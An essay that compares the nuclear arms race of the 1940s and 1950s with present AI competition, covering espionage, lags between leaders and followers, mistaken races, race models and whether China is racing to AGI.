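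Some later forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 forecasters commissioned by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected AI to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but the best system scored 50 per cent. In early 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Other forecasts overestimated progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists five years later.

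*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, gives Olympiad gold as an example of an achievement that could have served as an alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand on what it meant, which they had not. The researcher Oren Etzioni has suggested watching for "canaries", earlier achievements that would warn of AGI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that canaries help only if they come well before AGI.

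The social part of Yudkowsky's argument has held up less well. He wrote that people would never be able to say that AGI was imminent without fear of looking foolish. Company heads and American officials now say such things openly, and companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky allowed that this might happen "very soon before the end", so he could say that it confirms his view. But people evidently feel free to act without an agreed date.

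### Missing names and unread papers

Even when experts know a technology is possible, they may not know someone is building it. A secret project can be revealed when its scientists stop publishing. Ord writes that in 1940 Soviet physicists realised the Americans must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent scientists were disappearing from the journals. The Linda Hall Library dates the discovery to 1942, when the physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals, found that Britain, America and Germany had published nothing on fission for two years, and wrote to Stalin. The later date fits better with Weart's account, in which American physicists kept publishing until mid-1940.

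We do not know how much difference Flyorov's letter made. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and by early 1942 Soviet spies had reported the foreign projects anyway. The Germans may have reacted to much less information. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in their programme, later said that concern about an American bomb had changed the Nazi government's view of nuclear physics, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

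Open publications could also be revealing. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) argued from recent, mostly foreign papers that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. But physicists overlooked some of the most useful papers. In 1940 Soviet researchers published a correct measurement of how well graphite slows neutrons. The Germans, who had wrongly rejected graphite, apparently never noticed it. The Americans had made a similar measurement and kept it secret, and Weart thinks that publishing it might have changed the course of the war. The Germans' neglect of the Soviet paper is a reason to doubt this, although they would probably have paid more attention to a paper by Fermi.

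The paper announcing the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, was most useful to people who already knew why it mattered. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published it in June 1940 without seeing what the discovery had to do with fission. British physicists saw the connection at once and protested the publication. Soviet physicists found the paper only three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium. Ord thinks the Germans missed it as well, but he also dates their idea for a plutonium bomb to July 1940, the month after the paper appeared, so they may have read it.

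The British and Americans learned surprisingly little about the German programme, even though fear of a German bomb was a main reason for their own programmes. Ord finds that they did very little spying on it, which he considers especially puzzling because they put so much effort into sabotaging its heavy water supply. The United States made no great effort to find out how far the Germans had got until after the Normandy landings in June 1944, when it sent agents ahead of its advancing troops.

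### The value of knowing that it works

One of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb was feasible. Ord calls this "just a single bit of information", but without it a government risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Suppose a government believes a weapon project has a one-in-five chance of working. If it cares only about the average outcome, it should spend at most a fifth of what the weapon would be worth. Once it knows the weapon works, it can justify spending five times as much.

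The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, after learning about the foreign projects, and again immediately after Hiroshima. Proof that the bomb worked was probably only one reason for the second expansion. The war was also ending, which freed people and money, and Stalin could see what the bomb might do for American power.

Three days after Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, which described much of the project but left out implosion and other key details. The government meant the report to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. The first version accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The government removed the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

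### What outsiders can see of AI in 2026

A large AI project is much easier to see than the Manhattan Project was. Epoch AI tracks big data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is visible from above, and analysts can use it to estimate how much power a site can use and roughly how many chips it can run. A government could hardly build the data centres for the national project that Berg and Ho imagined unnoticed.

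It could, however, take over existing data centres. Levin and Maas pointed out in 2020 that an AGI project could be spread over many places and that a state could secretly support private companies. They still expected a secret American or Chinese project to cause persistent rumours, because AI research was so open, and they took the lack of credible rumours as evidence that there was no such project. This reasoning is weaker now that the leading companies publish much less about their methods. Flyorov could learn something from physicists' silence because they normally published, but an AI researcher may publish nothing simply because they work for a company.

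Satellites also cannot show what the chips are doing. The same data centre can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, which complicates both forecasting and verifying a treaty. The company that trains a new model is the first to know what it can do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. The model it used to reach gold at the 2025 Olympiad was also unreleased, and the company said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

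A delay like GPT-4's would matter more today. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every 89 days, as METR estimates, a seven-month gap would conceal about 2.4 doublings, or roughly a fivefold increase. Nobody outside the companies knows the current gap. Competition encourages them to release models quickly, while safety testing and a shortage of chips can delay releases. METR's inspection of Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders examine its internal progress, but the public still has to take the conclusions largely on trust.

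Companies can also reveal that something is feasible without releasing it. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result, every rival learned that a language model could reach gold. Knowing that something is feasible usually helps rivals less than it did in 1945, because the leading companies already invest heavily on the assumption that their models will keep improving. It would help them far more if the breakthrough were AI that could do AI research without people, since experts disagree about whether that is close. A company that achieved this would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and outsiders watching its data centres might see nothing unusual.

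## How long does the leader stay ahead?

A company that automated AI research in secret would keep its lead only until a rival automated it too. The usual benchmark for this lag is the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. The two countries matched each other's later weapons more quickly, and most leads in AI now last months.

### Lags between the nuclear powers

Ord adapts a table from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that shows when the first five nuclear powers acquired three technologies. The numbers in brackets are years behind the first country. A fusion bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission bomb to force light nuclei together and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb alone.

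| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 (4) | 1952 (7) | 1960 (15) | 1964 (19) |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 (1) | 1957 (5) | 1968 (16) | 1967 (15) |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 (1) | 1968 (9) | 1985 (26) | 1971 (12) |

The one-year lag for fusion depends on what counts as a fusion bomb. The Soviet device of 1953 used fusion but got most of its power from fission. The Soviet Union tested what Ord calls its first "true" fusion bomb in 1955, three years after the Americans.

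Which country led in intercontinental missiles depends on what counts as having one. The 1957 missile in AI Impacts' list of sudden jumps was Soviet and flew that August, more than a year before an American missile covered an intercontinental distance. Ord's dates fit the years when the two countries first had such missiles ready to fire, and by that standard the Americans were slightly ahead. Britain's date refers to Polaris missiles, which it bought from the United States.

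The longer lags are a poor measure of how hard it was to catch up, because the later countries did not all start trying in 1945. China tested its first fission bomb four years after France but tested a fusion bomb a year before France did.

### What the spies passed on

According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, security officers kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. Ord traces much of the most valuable information to a few people:

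| Date | Spy | Information |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister | A summary of the MAUD report |
| March 1943 | Probably Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme | A reactor can run on natural uranium, and makes plutonium that can be used in a bomb |
| October 1944 | Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos | A detailed description of the implosion bomb, and ways to purify plutonium |
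| September 1945 | David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos | The explosive lenses, and the initiator at the centre of the bomb |
| October 1945 | Fuchs, who had moved to Los Alamos in 1944 | Very detailed documents on the implosion bomb |

Some of the dates are uncertain. Ord writes elsewhere that the Soviets did not learn that implosion might be useful until March 1945, even though Hall had described it to them five months earlier. In any case, the Soviets received a great deal of material. Igor Kurchatov, who led their programme, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of documents came to about 3,000 pages.

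Many of the early leaks came through Britain, an American ally. According to an interview in the oral-history archive Voices of the Manhattan Project, Soviet intelligence spent several years failing to recruit the Americans it wanted, and for a couple of years learned about the project mainly from Britain. We also don't know about every spy. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that a man named Seborer had escaped historians' notice for 70 years.

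Estimates of the time spying saved the Soviets usually range from one to two years, and Richard Rhodes puts it at two. Ord attributes the two years mainly to early news of plutonium, which the Soviets would otherwise have learned about in August 1945. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* instead credits information about implosion and reactor poisoning, although the Smyth Report had revealed the importance of poisoning. If the usual range is right, the Soviet lag would have been five or six years without spies, so espionage shortened it by a fifth to a third.

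### Why it still took four years

On 20 August 1945, after Hiroshima had proved that an atomic bomb could work, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build one. Soviet physicists had a detailed design by October, but they did not test their copy of the Nagasaki bomb until August 1949. Kurchatov and his colleagues had planned on two and a half years, but trouble with the reactor that made their plutonium added another eighteen months, according to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare.

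Uranium was also scarce, and at the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. Kurchatov thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. The captured uranium may therefore have saved as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying.

Soviet scientists also did a good deal of the work themselves. They worked out without help that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, and they found the lattice layout almost as soon as their spies had corrected them about reactors. Some British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew far more than a spy could pass on, but knowing the design was much less useful without the factories, and Britain tested a bomb three years after the Soviet Union.

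The history of the hydrogen bomb supports the same conclusion. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Fuchs attended a conference on the weapon at Los Alamos less than four years before he confessed in January 1950. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* adds that Soviet intelligence knew the special properties of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, more than three years before anyone published them. But the design of the 1940s did not work, and the Americans did not find one that did until 1951, after Fuchs had gone to prison. The Soviet Union had its own working design by 1955. It took less time to match this design, which Fuchs could not have given it, than to copy the atomic bomb, which he had described in detail, probably because it now had the reactors and the experienced staff.

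The Americans did not know how long their lead would last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes forecasts made after the Japanese surrender of when the Soviets would build a bomb. These ranged from two years to twenty, and some forecasters thought the Soviets would never succeed. The first Soviet test shocked almost everyone. Forecasting a rival's progress towards AGI should be harder, because the Americans had one rival to consider and had already built the bomb themselves.

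### Would AI secrets leak as fast?

Ord concludes from the spying that researchers have to work on AI safety while they make AI more powerful. Some people have suggested leaving safety and control until just before AI reaches general intelligence. That plan requires a lead, since a developer that stops to work on safety must be confident that nobody will overtake it. But Ord expects ideas to leak even under Los Alamos security, and thinks they would reach rivals between two months and two years after their discovery. The rivals would then be just behind, and the leader would have almost no time for safety work.

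His range roughly fits the wartime dates. The MAUD report reached Moscow in two months. News that a reactor could run on natural uranium took about three months, counting from Fermi's experiment in December 1942. News of plutonium took two years from its discovery at Berkeley, or nearly three years from May 1940, when American physicists worked out in theory that it should suit a bomb.

It is less clear that rivals would be close behind once they had the ideas. After Fuchs gave the Soviets the full design of the plutonium bomb, they needed almost four more years to build one. How closely a rival could follow an AI developer depends on what it would need besides the ideas. AI differs from the bomb in two ways, one that would make following easier and one that would make it harder.

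A trained AI model consists of its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own chips without repeating the training. The nearest equivalent in 1945 would have been stealing the bomb itself, together with the ability to duplicate it. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner warns that if China stole the weights of a model that could automate AI research, it could skip the work of building one and use the stolen copy to make further progress. After such a theft, the lead could be even shorter than Ord's two months, because the thief would catch up as soon as the copy was running.

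Nobody can copy compute, so a thief would need chips to run a stolen model, and many more to have it do research on the scale of its original owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and should reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028.

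China could narrow the gap by smuggling in chips, much as the Soviets narrowed theirs by taking German uranium. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about eight times Horinger's capacity and roughly a third of all the compute in China. Making enough chips at home looks harder. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its usable domestic supply of memory in 2028, Epoch AI calculates that its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

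Chinese developers have less compute, but so far this has not left them years behind. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 150 for GPT-5. By Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Followers can use published research and distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Copying a capability is often cheaper than reaching it first, and many countries started bomb programmes after the war at a much lower cost than the Manhattan Project's.

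Ord's advice not to leave safety work until the end is therefore sounder than the argument he gives for it. It is good advice both because rivals can be close behind without stealing anything and because the leader may not know how close they are.

### The gaps in AI today

Several organisations have tried to measure how far behind the followers are. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. It also compares closed models, which customers can use only through their developers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI systems, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking.

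| Leader and follower | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, and Google, Anthropic or Meta | May 2026 | 2 to 4 |
| Closed and open-weight models, general ability | from January 2026 | 4 |
| Closed and open-weight models, hacking | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| American and Chinese models | since 2023 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |

The first row converts scores into time. In Epoch AI's data from May, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Google was a little over two months behind and Meta between three and four. The lead also changes hands quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025 and lost it to GPT-5.2 after 23 days. Gemini 3.1 Pro held it for two weeks in February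 and March 2026. The gaps between the top firms' scores are smaller than the uncertainty in those scores, so it is safer to call the firms level.

Even the larger gaps depend on the method. Epoch AI puts open-weight models eight points and four months behind, but at a pace of 14 points a year, eight points take almost seven months. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so there is rarely an earlier model with exactly the follower's score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher, and eight months after GPT-5, which scored slightly lower. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure the gap. One can match the follower to the next leading model above it, match it to the next one below, or compare smooth trend lines, which scaling01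 prefers.

The estimated lead also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results implied that its model was about two months behind, but CAISI estimated eight months, using a set of tests it had chosen beforehand, some of them unpublished. Developers can choose which benchmarks they report, and public test questions may end up in training data.

Percentages can make the gap look smaller still. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 per cent, citing Stanford's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent. But on CAISI's scale, a 200-point advantage triples the odds of solving a task, and GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which makes its odds about 12 times as good. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed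 about 7 per cent of the time.

Followers can also be much further behind on some skills than on others. In July 2026 British and American testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

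Its successor, released in October, did better. It matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July while both sides have improved. Opinions differ on how the gap will change. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that it could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, stresses that China has dozens of strong developers to America's three, so an American company has to stay ahead of whichever Chinese developer does best.

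Open weights also remove the long delays at the end of Ord's table. France got a fission bomb 15 years after the United States, and China 19 years after. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, anyone with enough chips could get hacking abilities that matched those of the best closed models from five months earlier. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

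### Is a lead decisive?

Even a lead of a few months would matter greatly if it let the leader dominate all rivals. Bostrom calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin during that time.

One explanation is that the Americans could have won but chose not to try. A commenter quoted in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong post, thinks the Americans probably had a decisive advantage and could have stopped the Soviets from building a bomb. John von Neumann favoured a preventive war. The Federation of American Scientists observes that the West was not inclined to use its monopoly for risky expansion, let alone a deliberate attack.

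The advantage was also probably not decisive. The Americans had only a handful of bombs in the first years, and slow bombers to carry them, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. By the time the Americans had a large arsenal, the Soviets had tested their own bomb. Having the bomb also did not help the Americans build the next weapon much faster. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the second is less reassuring about AI, because a superintelligent system might be able to improve itself and design other weapons.

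Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead rests on that difference. He imagines billions of automated scientists achieving a century of military progress in less than a decade. His example of a technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of drones could disable its missiles. If AI improved fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be sufficient.

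By his numbers, military technology would advance at a little over ten times its normal speed. A two-year lead would then equal 20 years of ordinary progress, about as much as the coalition had over Iraq. But a seven-month lead, the average for American models over Chinese ones, would equal only about six years. For seven months to equal 20 years, progress would have to be about 34 times as fast as normal. The coalition had also spent decades building its equipment and training people to use it, whereas a superintelligent system would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to close that gap quickly, which adds another assumption about speed.

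He also wants a lead for safety, so that the leader can pause for, say, six months at a critical moment. Such a pause would use up almost all of a seven-month lead. A single theft of the weights could end the lead altogether, which is why he emphasizes security so much.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive, and conclude that racing for it would be extremely dangerous. A state that believes its rival is about to gain permanent dominance has a strong reason to attack while it still can. They see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. A government's choice depends heavily on whether it thinks its rival is racing, and it may be wrong about that.

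## Was the rival really racing?

Twice in the twentieth century, the United States raced to build a weapon because it believed a dangerous enemy was racing too. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in 2022 that both beliefs were wrong. Nazi Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full bomb programme. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, though American estimates had run to hundreds. Belfield calls these "mistaken races" because the rival was not in fact racing. He worries that well-meaning people will come to believe in an "AGI gap" with China and start another.

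### The German decision of 1942

According to Belfield, Hitler's government turned down a crash programme in June 1942 for three reasons. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons needed the labour and materials. And Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

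Historians of the German programme support the main claim, but their work makes the outcome look less inevitable. Ord, drawing on Horst Kant and Cathryn Carson, reports that by April 1942 a German test reactor was producing more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans achieved this. After the war Heisenberg recognised that this had been the moment to ask for a much larger programme, because the result showed that a self-sustaining reaction was within reach, but the physicists did not ask. Their prototype reactor then had an accident, the work lost priority, and they never achieved a chain reaction. In the spring of 1942, the physics alone gave no reason to think that Germany was about to drop out.

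When Roosevelt first approved the atomic programme in October 1941, he was not yet wrong about Germany's decision, which came eight months later. But the United States had spent less than 1 per cent of the bomb's eventual cost by the time Groves took over in September 1942. Good intelligence from Berlin that summer would have arrived when nearly all the money was still unspent.

Belfield thinks that without the fear of Germany, the bomb might have come as much as a decade later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953. This is speculative. Physicists everywhere knew about fission, and some government would probably have paid for a bomb after the war.

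### Missiles, bombers and germs

For the missile gap, Belfield draws on the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, a research institute close to the Air Force. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and possibly by 1959. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg recalls learning in 1961 that the Soviets had four, while the United States had about forty. The declassified intelligence estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which is still fewer than the United States had.

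The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Army and Navy disputed the high estimates all along, but secrecy kept their doubts, and later the correction, from most people. It is still unclear whether John F. Kennedy believed in the gap when he campaigned on it. The false belief helps explain why the build-up began, but officials continued it for four years after they learned the belief was wrong. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965.

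Belfield adds two shorter cases. Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviets had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total. In the 1970s, Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, although President Nixon had shut down the American programme. Partly because of that assumption, they secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. An anthrax leak from a Soviet laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 100 people, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

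### A false belief can be a reasonable one

Ord thinks that racing Germany was reasonable on the evidence of the time. The German government had backed nuclear research since 1939, earlier than any other, and had the industry to build a bomb. Its great weakness was that it had driven out many of its scientists. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would win a Nobel Prize left soon after Hitler came to power, as did half of the nuclear physicists whose work was being cited before 1933. But nobody abroad could be sure that this loss would stop Germany from building a bomb. When Otto Frisch was asked why he had not dropped the idea of a bomb, he answered that Britain was at war and, correctly, that some German scientists were very probably working on the same idea.

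Einstein said in 1947 that he would have "done nothing" for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. Belfield presents Einstein's letter to Roosevelt as a mistake that he bitterly regretted. But nobody could have known in August 1939 that the Germans would fail, almost three years before they decided. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right at the time, so he and Ord disagree less than it appears.

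The Allies are easier to fault for not checking later whether Germany was really racing. They barely spied on the German programme until 1944, and by then their own spending was at its peak. That autumn Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, heard from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter. He was the only scientist to resign, and officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. Many colleagues who had also joined to deter a German bomb stayed on the project.

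Belfield concludes that we should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before we sprint ourselves. This standard would have been too strict in 1941, when even a modest chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb justified spending a great deal. It is more plausible for AGI, because if a hurried project could itself cause a catastrophe for everyone, racing is poor insurance and requires stronger evidence that a rival is racing.

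### Rivals who really raced

Belfield chose cases in which a government overestimated its rival, so we can't infer from them how often governments do this. He acknowledges that underestimates happen too, citing Americans who expected the first Soviet bomb to take a decade. Stalin's all-out effort after Hiroshima and the contest over the hydrogen bomb were both real races.

In 1957 Eisenhower knew the Soviet Union had a satellite programme, but he underestimated its progress and gave the American one low priority. Sputnik surprised Washington that October. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. The United States suspected a programme, but other countries did not realise how far it had got.

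The Soviet biological weapons programme involved mistakes on both sides. The Soviets raced against an American programme that no longer existed, and any American who trusted the treaty missed the Soviet one. A government that learned from Belfield's cases to discount every alarm would have missed it too.

### When better information makes a race safer

Belfield advises finding out whether the rival is racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues built a formal model in which information about a rival can make a race either safer or more dangerous. In the model, two states compete to develop a powerful military technology. Each has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance equals its capability minus its safety. The winner uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability that this goes well. A disaster hits both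 states equally.

A state values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. The first state's chance of winning is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is low, luck often decides the winner. When m is very high, the better performer almost always wins.

Suppose that the better performer always wins, that enmity is 0.5, and that the leader's capability is 0.9. If the leader knows that its rival's capability is 0.5, it can choose a safety level as high as 0.8. The rival's expected payoff from losing is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it gains nothing by cutting its own safety below 0.4 to win. At those levels both states perform at 0.1, which is just enough for the leader to win, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If the rival's capability is 0.8, the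 leader's safety level falls to 0.2 by the same reasoning, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. A leader that does not know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

So learning the size of the gap reduces the risk if the rival is far behind but increases it if the rival is close. If the rival in this example is equally likely to be anywhere below the leader, knowing the gap lowers the average risk from 40 to about 28 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this knowledge can raise the average risk when the race is very decisive and the rivals are bitter enemies. As luck becomes more important, a state gains less by cutting corners, and open information becomes the safer option.

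The model supports Belfield's advice if the rival turns out not to be trying. In the example, a leader who learned that its rival was at least 0.5 behind would take no risk. But both states in the model are always racing, so it includes uncertainty about a rival's ability but leaves out uncertainty about its intentions, which was the problem in 1942.

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues also fits the missile gap badly. In the model, a state that knows it is far behind gives up, so they suggest that the United States might not have raced if the Soviets had shown that they really were far ahead. But a government that could see hundreds of missiles able to destroy its bombers would surely have built its own faster. Sputnik fits the model better. Once the Americans knew they were narrowly behind, they hurried, and they had a satellite in orbit within four months.

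### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race between the United States and China for decisive AI is largely a fiction, but that believing in it could make it real. In The Wire China that year, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. The leaders mainly wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports.

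More recent policy documents fit this description. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". It has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, as a state project would need to. Chinese developers also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, has raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also think that AGI will need a body to learn about the physical world, so they would not put all their resources into larger language models.

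Chinese developers' openness is further evidence that China is not racing to build AGI. In the 1940s the Americans and British stopped publishing their nuclear research, but several of China's best developers let anyone download their models, and the government encourages this. A government that expected AGI to bring lasting dominance would be unlikely to allow it for long. If the government suddenly ended the practice, that would suggest its intentions had changed.

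These sources are not independent, since Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article. But the plans are public, and the specialists at the Carnegie Endowment and Brookings whom Transformer quotes read Chinese policy in much the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still said in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

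### The case that the race is real

Many of the best-known arguments for racing are about the stakes and contain little evidence about China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes racing, reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei say a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. The White House's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win. These claims could be true even if China were not trying to build AGI. Altman made a factual claim about China in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that it had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

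Better evidence comes from China. In 2017 its government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a plan by the Bank of China to invest 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, and a report that the authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Chinese models trail American ones by months, so China would start a sprint from close behind. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese companies could probably follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence. Its author nevertheless rejects the idea of a race with a clear end point.

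All this shows that China is competing hard in AI, but it could be doing so without a national drive for AGI. That is only slightly reassuring, because the chips, data centres and engineers a country acquires for ordinary uses would also help it sprint towards AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the Communist Party will eventually "wake up" to AGI. We can't refute that prediction by pointing to today's five-year plan, so those who make it should say what early signs they expect to see.

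Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, and tracking government spending and the location of compute. Compute may be the most useful sign in China's case, because China has so little that a large AGI project would probably have to take chips from other users. Outsiders could still miss that change. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. American analysts settled the missile question by finding out how many launch sites there were, but analysts today cannot tell from outside a data centre what it is computing.

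An American sprint might also cause the Chinese one. The AI Action Plan, which opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance, came out in 2025 while Chinese and foreign experts were meeting in Shanghai. One Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* grants that a country can easily win a race if it is the only runner, but asks what it would do when its rivals caught up a year or two later.

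### Companies racing each other

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do think there is a race to AGI, but among American companies. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes two races, one among roughly five companies and one between the superpowers. The race among companies can continue whatever either government intends, and the leading companies are only a few months apart. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, if coming first is decisive, the most dangerous situation is a small gap that the competitors know well. They also find that competitors spend less on safety when the loser's carelessness, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. AI seems likely to fit that case, since every leading company trains and tests powerful models whether or not it is ahead.

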